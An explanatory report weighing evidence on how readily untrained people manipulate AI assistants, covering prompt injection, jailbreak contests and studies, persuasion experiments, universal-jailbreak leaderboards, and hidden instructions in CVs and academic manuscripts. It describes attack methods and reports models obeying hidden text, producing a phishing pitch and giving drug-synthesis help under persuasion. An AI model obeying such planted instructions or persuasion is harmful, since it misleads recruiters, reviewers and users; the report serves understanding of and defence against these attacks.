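# How easily non-experts can manipulate AI assistants

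## Two ways to manipulate an assistant, and how to measure the skill they take

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a product built on a language model that answers questions or carries out tasks. People manipulate an assistant when they get it to produce something that its developer or user did not want. Most of the known methods consist of writing and don't require breaking into a computer. Someone types a persuasive request, hides an instruction in a document that an assistant will later read, or puts a false claim on a web page for an assistant to find. How many people could manipulate an assistant depends a good deal on the goal, since getting one odd answer once is much easier than steering what an assistant tells strangers week after week.

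### Why words are enough

A language model takes in text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), then the next, until it has produced a reply. Anything meant to control the reply therefore has to be supplied as text. The developer writes standing instructions in ordinary prose, called the system prompt, and software adds the user's message to them. If the assistant has looked something up on the web, the software also adds the text of the pages it found.

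IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of a translation app whose system prompt tells the model to translate whatever follows into French. If the user enters an instruction instead of text to translate, the model receives two instructions, both in plain English. Real assistants have somewhat better defences, because developers label each piece of text as coming from the system, the user or a tool such as web search. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer the source of a passage largely from its style, and tend to rely on the style when it conflicts with the label.

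Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which a person types a database command into a form field meant for a name or address, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix beforehand which part of the input is command and which part is data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warns against expecting the same solution for language models. He argues that a model only predicts the next token, without separating instructions from data, and that developers may never fully fix the vulnerability.

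Developers can train a model to rank the sources of its instructions. OpenAI ranks the system first, then the developer, the user and tools, so a model should ignore an instruction on a web page if it conflicts with one from a higher source. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports the results of extra training of this kind on one small model, GPT-5 Mini. The score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 on tests where the user's message conflicted with the developer's, but stayed at 0.86 on tests where the developer's conflicted with the system's. The training made the model more likely to follow the ranking in the first kind of conflict but did not guarantee it. If 0.95 means that about one conflict in twenty still goes the wrong way, a person who can choose the wording and try again may still succeed.

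### From a question to a cited answer

AI search is the assistant feature that retrieves web pages and writes one answer from them, usually with citations. Companies outline the stages of this process but don't publish their ranking rules, so much of what outsiders know comes from asking thousands of questions and examining the answers.

Assistants sometimes answer without searching, and then a newly planted page cannot affect the answer. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, looked at 80 real prompts to ChatGPT and found that it ran searches for 18 of the 23 commercial ones but only 2 of the 55 informational ones. (Tannenbaum works for a company that sells visibility in AI answers, and the sample is small.) Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it places above its search results, also appear for some kinds of query more than others. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring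 Google AI Overviews*, issued 55,393 trending queries over 40 days and got an overview for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

When the assistant does search, it first rewrites the question. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a researcher who asks about the latest cancer drugs that target a particular protein. ChatGPT turns this into a short search query, looks at the results and may then send narrower queries. Google calls its version query fan-out. In its example, a single question about a weedy lawn might become separate searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. A would-be manipulator never sees these queries, and they can differ between two people who typed the same thing, since ChatGPT may use a user's approximate location and saved memories when it writes them.

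The queries then go to a search index, which is the main way outsiders can influence the answer. Google's AI features draw on its ordinary Search index, while ChatGPT sometimes passes queries to other search providers. Anyone who can get a page into the right index has a chance of supplying material for the answer. They don't need their own site. Google tells website owners that its AI features can show what people are saying in blogs, videos and forum discussions. Much of that is user-generated content, meaning pages where ordinary account holders can add text.

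Ranking and filtering reduce the number of candidate pages. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a reranker, a component that scores each retrieved page for relevance and credibility, and Google says that separate systems block spam. A site can be cited in an answer without ranking high in ordinary search. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same query. The cited domains were, on the whole, more credible than the first-page ones, so this difference doesn't suggest that the filtering failed.

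The surviving passages go into the model's input with the system prompt and the question, and the model writes its answer. A stranger's text is then in the same input as the developer's instructions. The model may rely heavily on a passage or ignore it.

Finally, the presence or absence of a citation doesn't prove whether a page influenced an answer. Xu and colleagues broke the overviews into 98,020 separate claims, checked them against the cited pages, and judged 11.0% unsupported. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and another 7.0% did not appear in the page text that the researchers could retrieve. Tannenbaum ran sixteen prompts ten times each and found four that never produced a citation, yet answers without citations still named well-known brands. To trace influence without relying on citations, researchers plant a marker, which is a distinctive invented phrase or number,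 and check whether it reappears in an answer.

An attacker can also tamper with the data developers use to train the model. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* describes researchers who spent $60 on web domains and filled them with images of their choosing, which then ended up in large training sets. This method is slow because it has no effect until someone trains a model on the data.

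### Instructions and claims

Prompt-level manipulation changes an assistant's behaviour with text that works as a request or an instruction. In 2023 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, added a line to his online biography in white text that human readers couldn't see. In it, he asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot to include the word "cow" in its output. Bing later generated a biography that praised his awards but said that, unfortunately, none of them were for his work with cows.

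Security researchers classify this kind of manipulation by how the instruction reaches the assistant. In direct prompt injection, the person typing supplies it. A jailbreak, in which a user gets an assistant to break its own safety rules, also reaches the assistant this way. IBM treats jailbreaking as a separate technique, while NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes it as a direct attack. In indirect prompt injection, someone places the instruction in a document or web page that an assistant reads on another person's behalf, as with Narayanan's cow. Greshake, Abdelnabi, Mishra and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot. They point out that people had previously assumed the attacker would be the person typing.

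In content-level manipulation, a person publishes ordinary-looking claims, containing no instructions, where the assistant will find them. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) gives the example of shoppers who ask for the best and cheapest smartphone. The assistant is likely to recommend a shop whose page claims to sell the best and cheapest smartphones, even if the claim is false. In doing so, the assistant is more or less doing its job, which is to find a page that matches the question and pass on its contents.

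This makes content-level manipulation hard to forbid. Matching a page's wording to what people search for is standard advice in search engine optimization (SEO), the work of making pages rank higher, and Nestaas and colleagues doubt that anyone can clearly distinguish it from an attack. A filter that looks for hidden commands will find none in the smartphone page, so it would have to assess whether the page is true.

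Liu and colleagues add that ordinary posts are easier to write, because an injected instruction has to survive the retrieval stages and still work as an instruction, whereas a post only has to look like evidence. But a successful instruction can change what the assistant does, while a false claim mostly changes what it asserts. IBM gives the example of an assistant with access to someone's files that forwards private documents. In some of these cases, source ranking offers no protection because the user has given the assistant the document and asked it to read it.

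### Who gets misled

A person who jailbreaks an assistant knows what they asked for and wants the forbidden answer, so the jailbreak doesn't directly mislead anyone. Any harm to other people comes from what that person does next.

Planted text misleads a user who asked an honest question. David C's example is a recruiter who has a model score job applications, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The recruiter sees a favourable verdict and has no particular reason to doubt it. The smartphone shopper is in the same position, as is anyone who asks an assistant to summarise a forum thread where a stranger has left an instruction. NIST describes such attacks as turning users' trust in the system into a weapon. The attacker is also at a disadvantage, because they usually aren't there when the user asks the question.

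### What "easy" means

A technique can cost little but rarely work, or need no training but take a month. So it helps to ask in each case what the person already had to know, how long the work took, how much it cost, what access it needed, how many attempts were made, how often it succeeded and how long the effect lasted.

IBM and MIT Technology Review both stress that people don't need to program to manipulate an assistant. That's true, but manipulation may still take other skills. Only a test with untrained people can show how often they succeed.

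The access needed to manipulate an assistant varies. NIST separates query access, the ability to send a system messages, from resource control, the ability to alter material that the system will read. Query access to the big assistants requires at most an ordinary account. Resource control might mean editing one's own CV, which anyone can do, or posting on a site that assistants already cite, which depends on that site's rules. Liu and colleagues measured posting access to such sites by trying to open accounts and publish, noting identity checks, posting limits, review delays and the risk of deletion.

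A success rate needs to be read alongside the number of attempts, because the same rate is more useful to someone who can retry. Suppose a jailbreak prompt works one time in ten. Someone who tries it in twenty fresh conversations has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of getting through at least once (if the tries are independent, which is a generous assumption), and once may be all they need. Now suppose a planted page also sways one answer in ten. If twenty people ask, two on average get the false answer, and the person who planted the page can't retry for the other eighteen, so they have little control over what most people are told.

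A single screenshot is therefore weak evidence of reliability. Tannenbaum measured how often answers that cite a company's site also mention its brand, though these figures concern companies' own websites rather than false claims. When the assistant had not searched for the brand by name, such answers mentioned it 49.0% of the time on GPT and 58.4% on Gemini. Because a cited page may not affect an answer's text, Liu and colleagues separately count the share of answers that cite one of their pages and the share whose text contains one of their markers. They state that they do not claim reliable manipulation of arbitrary answers.

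Time and money are easier to count, as long as hours of work are kept separate from days spent waiting for an index to pick up a page. How long a manipulation lasts is harder to measure. A jailbreak lasts for one conversation, but a planted page can keep working as long as it stays in the index, and possibly longer if the search system keeps an old copy. For this reason, Liu and colleagues kept asking questions after deleting their own test posts.

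Discovering an attack can take much more skill than reusing one. Some of the attacks that NIST catalogues come from mathematical optimisation, in which a program searches for a string of text that makes a model comply, sometimes using the model's internal values. Finding an attack this way takes real expertise, but anyone can then copy and paste it. NIST notes that some attacks work across many requests or on models other than the one they were found on. People were already trading jailbreaks on Reddit by 2023. Planted content can also be easier to reuse than to devise, and Liu and colleagues have said they will withhold the templates behind their test posts to avoid making attacks easier for others.

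Copied techniques become less effective over time. OpenAI has said that it adds known jailbreaks to its training data to teach its models to resist them, and David C expects that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts against a given system. A person's borrowed prompt may no longer work, and what they can do after it fails is a fairer test of their own skill.

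## Getting an assistant to break its rules: what untrained people manage

### A contest with an easy first level

From June to September 2023, Immersive Labs, a company that sells cybersecurity training, challenged people to trick a chatbot into revealing a secret password. The challenge had ten levels, with stronger defences at each one. Immersive Labs (2024) reported that 34,555 people took part and made 316,637 submissions, and that 88% of participants got a password on at least one level and 17% on all ten. The report concluded that people of all skill levels can manipulate chatbots.

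The 88% is much less impressive than it sounds, because it includes people who got past only the first level. At that level, according to John Blythe, the company's director of cyber psychology, anyone could get the password from the bot just by asking. The 17% is more informative because it counts only the people who got past every defence the company had set up, nearly 5,900 in all. Blythe adds that many of the participants weren't security experts, though this may not be true of those 5,900.

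Even the 17% is hard to generalize from. eSecurity Planet's *Immersive Labs Study Reveals AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability in Bots* describes people of various ages, industries and places, but all were volunteers. People who volunteer for a hacking puzzle are probably better at it, or at least more persistent, than people who don't. Immersive Labs also says the 34,555 completed the entire challenge. Since only 17% passed, this may mean that the company left out people who gave up early, in which case the percentages are too high even for volunteers.

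The target was also a toy bot that Immersive Labs built using ChatGPT, and the company decided how well to defend it. Participants knew that the bot held a password and lost nothing by failing, whereas a company with a real product can watch for repeated attempts and close the account. Someone who gets a forbidden recipe out of a real assistant may not know whether it is right. Immersive Labs also had a commercial reason to present the results as alarming, because it sells training against this sort of threat. The contest is decent evidence that several thousand people could trick one small bot in 2023, but weak evidence about ChatGPT or Gemini.

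Another security company, Pangea, later ran a similar contest with three levels. According to BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, more than 800 participants made nearly 330,000 attempts, or about 400 each, and roughly one attempt in ten got past basic guardrails. With that many retries, most participants in a contest can succeed even if most of their attempts fail.

### Novices and experts on the same task

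Yu, Liu and colleagues (*Don't Listen To Me*, 2024) ran a much smaller test with better controls. They recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth. All had used ChatGPT before, and nearly two-thirds were aged 18 to 25. Each person rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10, and the researchers called those who answered 5 or below novices and the rest experts. The "experts" therefore only had to say they knew a fair amount about jailbreaks, not work in security.

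The researchers then divided the 46 novices and 46 experts into four groups of 23. One group of novices and one of experts had to write their prompts alone. The other two groups could ask ChatGPT for help. Everyone's task was to get GPT-3.5, then a widely used model, to write a believable fake news story. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted, and they received a $15 gift card.

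Yu and colleagues graded the responses by hand, giving 0 for a refusal and 2 or 3 for the more detailed stories. They looked at each person's best score and at the sum of their scores, which shows whether the person succeeded repeatedly.

| Group (23 people each) | How they did |
|---|---|
| Experts, alone | More likely than novices to reach a best score of 2 or 3, and generally higher totals |
| Experts, with ChatGPT | The same advantage over novices |
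| Novices, alone | Lower scores overall; some novices failed at every attempt |
| Novices, with ChatGPT | Lower scores overall; no significant gain from the help |

The paper plots the scores of the four groups but doesn't state what share of novices succeeded, or give a success rate for any group. According to its abstract, users often succeeded regardless of expertise. That's fair if it means that many novices succeeded, but the results show that expertise helped. ChatGPT's assistance made no statistically significant difference across novices and experts together (p = 0.1159, against a threshold of 0.1). With only 46 people on each side of that comparison, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

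Of the 46 novices, 39 began by typing the forbidden request more or less as it stood, which failed every time. Only 11 experts did this. Next, 21 of the novices tried small changes to the request, and those failed too. By contrast, 41 experts imitated jailbreaks that were already in circulation. So a good part of the experts' advantage was probably knowing other people's prompts, which a novice could learn in an afternoon of reading.

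Novices who kept going often arrived at similar strategies by themselves, and their prompts were more varied than the experts'. They also came up with an approach that the researchers had not found in their collection of 448 jailbreak prompts from the internet. Everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer.

Still, the participants often failed. Yu and colleagues later reused 766 unsuccessful attempts from these sessions, more than eight per person. Those who succeeded also gained little, since most adults can write a fake news story without help. Developers guard against that sort of request less closely than, say, requests for instructions for a biological weapon. The study is good evidence that in the GPT-3.5 era a patient beginner had a reasonable chance of getting a mildly forbidden answer.

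### Were lay prompts as good as expert ones?

Penn State announced in *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* that everyday users' strategies were just as effective as expert techniques at producing biased answers. The underlying study, *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* by Guo, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, examined a university contest from autumn 2023. Fifty-two people submitted 75 prompts that had produced a biased answer, mostly from ChatGPT, with a screenshot of each answer as proof.

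A single screenshot might be a fluke, so after discarding nine prompts, the researchers ran the other 66 many times on several models. Fifty-three of the 66 (80%) consistently produced the same bias.

But Guo and colleagues compared the participants' strategies with ones experts had described in earlier papers. The study had no expert group, so "just as effective" isn't based on a direct test of lay people against experts. The 80% isn't a success rate for lay people, because participants submitted only the prompts that had worked. In about half of the retests, the researchers also rewrote the prompt as a choice between two options and told the model to answer with nothing else, which made it harder for the model to decline.

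A more basic problem with calling this jailbreaking is that nobody had to overcome a refusal. In the winning entry, models rated a person with clear skin as more trustworthy than a person with acne. Someone had thought of a question that exposed an unpleasant bias. Lay people may well be as good as experts at finding such questions, perhaps better, since there are more of them and they have more varied lives. But that doesn't mean they're as good at getting an assistant to do something it has been trained to refuse.

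### Ordinary persuasion

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Wharton business school, tested whether persuasion techniques that work on people also work on AI models. It used seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, including flattery and appeals to authority. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. They compared each persuasive prompt with one of similar length and tone that left out the technique. The model complied with 33.3% of the plain prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

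Persuasion raised compliance about as much for drug requests as for harmless insults. Schneier's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* reports increases from 28.1% to 67.4% for insults and from 38.5% to 76.5% for drugs.

Wharton now labels that work preliminary. In the follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models that reason before they answer: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They dropped the insults and asked only how to synthesize six regulated substances. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Every technique raised compliance on every model, and the increase was statistically significant in 19 of the 21 combinations.

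Persuasive prompts raised the compliance rate by about 45%, and the odds of an unsafe answer, in the strict sense, slightly less than doubled. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, overstated this a little when it reported that the odds more than doubled. The magazine also highlighted a case in which one change of wording raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rate from 6% to 66%, but most of the effects were much smaller.

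The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so 35.3% isn't the rate for drug questions in general. They also counted an answer as compliance if it named the chemicals but withheld the quantities or temperatures. They tested the smaller, cheaper models in each company's range.

What I would expect a stranger to the field to miss is how much of the compliance had nothing to do with persuasion.

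Over a third of the requests worked without any persuasion. If conversations were independent, making a plain request in two separate conversations would succeed at least once about 58% of the time, which is better than one persuasive request. The real figure would be lower because some models refuse requests about some substances nearly every time. For many of these questions, a beginner would do about as well by repeating a plain request as by using persuasion.

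The smaller effect in 2026 fits with better defences, but the request was also harder than the one in 2025, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, quotes Meincke and Shapiro as saying that compliance rates plummet when newer models detect a persuasion tactic. The team therefore had to make its prompts subtler, which is a more telling change than the smaller effect. Meincke is right that people may not need to be computer security experts to do this, but the prompts in these experiments came from a team that included Cialdini himself, and no untrained people took part.

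### From ten minutes to seven hours

Specialists in breaking assistants have measured the change in defences more directly. They mostly look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests rather than just one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models that came out six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, the institute's experts needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model and over 7 hours to break the later one.

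The institute describes this as a difference of about 40 times. The experts broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the later model. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

This compares only two models on one subject, so predicting 280 hours for the next release from it would be a mistake. Xander Davies, who works on the institute's testing team, gives the same two times in a talk. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) also calls hours of effort a pretty rough metric and points out that attackers improve along with defenders. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

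The institute's experts were still finding jailbreaks in 2026. CybersecAsia reported that they found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours. Penligent, a security company summarising OpenAI's documentation, reports that they also found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

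The institute found little evidence that models become harder to fool simply by becoming more capable. It compared models' resistance in a public attack competition with their scores on a test of scientific knowledge, and the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvement to companies' investment in defences, such as separate programs that monitor a conversation and flag harmful content. The improvement is uneven because companies have to choose where to focus their efforts.

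### Why the reports disagree

Davies says the evidence can confuse outsiders because breaking an assistant looks very easy on social media and very hard in some companies' papers. Both impressions can be accurate, even for the same product, because the difficulty can depend on the type of request. His team took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes to jailbreak it for other harmful requests.

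The time needed to jailbreak a model also varies by company. When Davies and his colleagues tested recent models from several providers, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about 5 hours. Sometimes no jailbreak is needed. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues asked models to write persuasively about topics such as radicalisation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never did.

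The widest gap appears in tests by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. In June and July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models against combinations of known jailbreak techniques. A computer program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced specialist chose another 500. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, four about weapons and one about cyberattacks.

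| Model | Successes among 1,000 random combinations | Successes among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 estimate comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It applies to this method of searching and doesn't mean the two strongest models were unbreakable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

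A newer release may be safer in some areas but not others. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The specialist's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was as easy to break as Grok 4.3 or easier.

Whether popular chatbots are still easy to fool in 2026 depends on the chatbot and the request. An untrained person who will settle for any rude, biased or mildly forbidden answer from any assistant has a good chance of getting one, because they don't need a universal jailbreak and can try another product when one refuses. Getting reliable help with a biological weapon from one of the best-defended models has taken specialists hours.

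### Can borrowed prompts and automated attacks replace skill?

One argument is that the hours experts need to find a jailbreak don't matter, because a novice can paste in someone else's, and a program that finds jailbreaks might save everyone that work.

The UK institute broke one model in 10 minutes using an attack that anyone could have looked up. In the same report, the institute says some very recent systems were still susceptible to basic, widely accessible jailbreaks. FAR.AI drew most of its techniques from public sources and estimates that a person could find some of the building blocks with about 15 minutes of searching.

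FAR.AI's researchers mostly rewrote the prompts they found, because they expected developers to have already patched the popular ones. Patches can follow quickly, as they did with Claude Fable 5. According to CybersecAsia, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak shortly after the model's launch, and the US government responded with export controls that led to a temporary worldwide shutdown. Anthropic brought the model back with an updated filter that it says blocks that attack more than 99% of the time. A novice who copied the attack a month late would probably have had to adapt it.

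Adapting is where experience seems to help. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the specialist's combinations were universal jailbreaks, about 12 times the 6.3% rate for random combinations. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the specialist's rate was 46%, about 26 times the random rate of 1.8%. The gap is large, but these results come from one specialist, and another might do better or worse.

The random search still worked. On a weakly defended model, a program with no judgement can make up for poorly chosen attempts by making many of them, for less than $300. Expertise saves money there but isn't strictly needed. On the two well-defended models, the specialist found nothing either, so experience with these techniques wasn't enough.

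The $58 cost applies only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which includes 67 prepared techniques and an automated way of judging whether each answer was really harmful. Fifteen researchers and staff are named on the report. A beginner would first have to build or find a rough version of the toolkit.

Yu and colleagues built a prototype that automated attacks by having one model repeatedly rewrite a failed prompt and check the result. It turned 729 of the 766 failed prompts from their user study (95%) into successes, which suggests that many participants had come close to succeeding. However, the models it succeeded against were from the same early generation as those in the rest of the study.

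Later defences are tougher. For example, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts covering 7,826 harmful requests.

Both models resisted most of the attacks. Fixed tricks for disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from programs that adjusted their approach after each reply. The researchers used HackAgent, which Franco (2026) describes as an open-source toolkit that sets an attacking model against a target. Other people can therefore use it, although a developer may notice and ban an account that sends thousands of harmful requests.

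In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a fully automated attack that got through an Anthropic defence system. Human testers had achieved only one complete success against that system in over 3,700 hours. Wu, Wang and colleagues used AI to turn published jailbreak research into reusable tests, which succeeded in 76% of cases across six methods (*Paper2Skill*, November 2026).

These results support a narrower version of the argument. Specialists can put their skill into a program that takes less skill to run than to write. How much less is uncertain, because the researchers ran these systems themselves rather than testing them with novices. The user still has to obtain a working tool, set it up, pay for the attempts and recognise a useful answer. For the best-defended models, the user also has to do this before the developer fixes the weakness.

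## Hidden instructions in CVs, academic papers and web pages

Arvind Narayanan hid a request for the word "cow" on his own web page by writing one polite sentence and changing its font colour. He needed nobody's permission and wrote no code. In April 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that the result illustrated how easy it was to manipulate these systems.

This was only one biography, though, and the magazine doesn't mention how many others Bing wrote without including the word. The conditions also favored Narayanan, because a question about him was likely to lead Bing to his own page, and a stray word about cows doesn't get in the way of writing a biography. The test showed that Bing could act on hidden text, but not how often it would or whether it would obey a request that harmed someone.

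Kai Greshake, a security researcher, tested a harmful hidden instruction that would only have required a victim to visit a web page. He hid it on a site he had made and opened the site in Microsoft's Edge browser, which had the Bing chatbot built in. The chatbot produced a pitch that seemed to come from a Microsoft employee selling discounted products, and tried to get the user's credit card details.

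### Job applicants

After Narayanan, many people used white text to try to get a job interview. Tom Oliver, 23, got the idea from TikTok in July 2025 and added a hidden instruction to his CV straight away. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, found it when he changed the font to black. According to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), which reprints a New York Times report, Taylor rang Oliver to discuss it and got "a bit of an apology, a bit of a laugh", but Oliver didn't get the job.

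Greenhouse, a hiring platform, estimated that 1% of the CVs it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained hidden instructions. ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm, finds hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, or roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, but that figure covers hidden text of any kind, including the invisible keyword lists that applicants used long before ChatGPT.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment platform hireEZ for text too small or too faint to see. They then used a language model to judge whether each hidden passage was an attempt to influence the screening, which flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%. In more than 90% of those, the hidden text only added material about the applicant, such as skills, and contained no instruction to an AI. Based on the proportions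 in the paper's two sets of CVs, roughly 140 contained an instruction, or about one in 1,400 of all the CVs searched.

Even the 1% may be slightly high, because manual checks suggested that about one in seven flagged CVs was a false alarm, such as decorative text or a fragment of a watermark. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that the practice has grown noticeably in the past one to two years, but in the longer-running set, the rate was 0.6% to 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. They suspect it fell because applicants became more cautious as employers caught on.

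They didn't test whether any of the hidden text worked, so the evidence from real hiring is mostly anecdotes. One graduate told the New York Times that she got a single interview from about 60 applications with her normal CV. She then had ChatGPT write hidden prompts for it, sent the new version to about 30 employers, and got six interviews and a job at a medical business. If the two batches of applications were otherwise alike, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 200 times. But the batches may well have differed, since she could have applied for different jobs or at a better time. Reporters looking for people who use a trick also tend to find those who think it worked.

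In a controlled experiment, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026, *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*) asked models to rank ten made-up CVs for an IT support job, with one sentence added to one of the CVs. When all ten candidates had five years' experience, a sentence telling the model to prefer that candidate moved the CV up in 85.4% of rounds on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 59.7% on GPT-4o mini. A sentence that only praised the candidate was just as effective on DeepSeek-V3.2 but worked in only 7.4% of rounds on GPT-4o mini.

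The researchers also tested a mixed pool of five candidates with ten years' experience and five with five years'. They say weaker candidates occasionally overtook stronger ones, but judging by their averages, this seems to have been more common. On DeepSeek, the instruction raised a less experienced candidate by an average of 6.5 places. If the model would otherwise have ranked all the more experienced candidates first, a typical less experienced one moved from eighth place to first or second. On GPT-4o mini, the average gain was 2.6 places.

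The advantage also shrank as more CVs in the pool contained the sentence, since several applicants can't all be ranked first. On DeepSeek, the advantage had almost vanished once about 80% of the CVs contained it.

Hidden instructions are a real problem for an employer who feeds whole CVs to a cheap model and asks for a ranking, but recruiters say that few employers do that. In *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* (Rumage, 2025), the recruiter Mike Peditto explains that hiring software usually checks a CV against criteria set by the employer, and that a person then reads it and decides. The software also strips out the formatting, so hidden white text becomes visible. Many systems automatically reject applicants only for their answers to "knockout questions", such as whether they speak Spanish, and a hidden prompt can't change those answers.

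*Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025) quotes Max Leaming, who runs data analytics at ManpowerGroup, as saying that the odds of a hidden prompt working had been okay two years earlier but were now "incredibly slim". His company built one of the scanners, so he would be expected to say this, and the New York Times report mentions prompts that got past ManpowerGroup's system and were found only later. I'd still put more weight on the recruiters than on the two or three applicants who reported success, because the recruiters know what their software does with a CV and the applicants are guessing.

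Applicants who hide text in their CVs risk rejection. Natalie Park, a recruiter at an e-commerce company, finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidate each time. Fame Razak, a London consultant, got five interview invitations within days of adding a hidden prompt to his CV, but at least one recruiter turned him down after discovering it. Taylor says that some managers take it as a sign of original thinking. Zhang and colleagues' program, which hireEZ now uses, looks for text that a person can't see and costs about a hundredth of a cent per CV. Two general-purpose detectors that look for suspicious instructions caught only 5% and 7% of the manipulated CVs, because most of those CVs contained no instructions.

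Some job seekers still hide prompts in their applications despite the warnings. *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* (Srivastava, September 2026) describes an application for a legal compliance job that contained about 1,500 characters of white text.

### Researchers

Academics face a similar temptation, because some of the researchers who review papers before publication hand the work to a chatbot. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) found hidden requests for praise in 17 preprints, which are manuscripts that authors post online before review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda, KAIST, Peking University and Columbia, and most worked in computer science.

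Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, repeated the search and found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts. Ten asked only for a positive review, three asked the AI to recommend acceptance and two did both. The other three outlined the whole review, listing strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Although the writers were computer scientists, most of them copied and pasted their prompts. Seven of the 18 used exactly the same words. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* traces the trend to a social media post by a researcher at Nvidia, which would explain the repetition.

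Eighteen is a small number, but Lin calls it a lower bound. He searched only for known phrases in public preprints, and an author could hide a prompt in the version sent to a conference, then remove it before posting the paper online.

None of these reports identifies a paper that was accepted because of its hidden prompt. A KAIST paper with a hidden prompt had passed review and was due to appear at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), but its reviewers may have been humans who liked the paper. Its co-author called the prompt inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn.

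Laboratory tests suggest that hidden prompts could work on a careless reviewer. Lin cites *Are We There Yet?*, a 2024 study by R. Ye and colleagues, in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that very simple injections could push acceptance to 100%. However, many of the models recommended accepting over 95% of papers anyway, so an author who hid a prompt in a paper reviewed by one of them would take a risk for almost no gain. In Lin's own test, the hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

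Some authors defended themselves. A Waseda professor told Nikkei Asia that the prompts were a counter to "lazy reviewers", since many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI and a human reviewer would never see the text. Lin argues that a real trap would expose the use of AI without helping the author, for example by making the AI review a different paper, but all of these prompts asked for favourable treatment.

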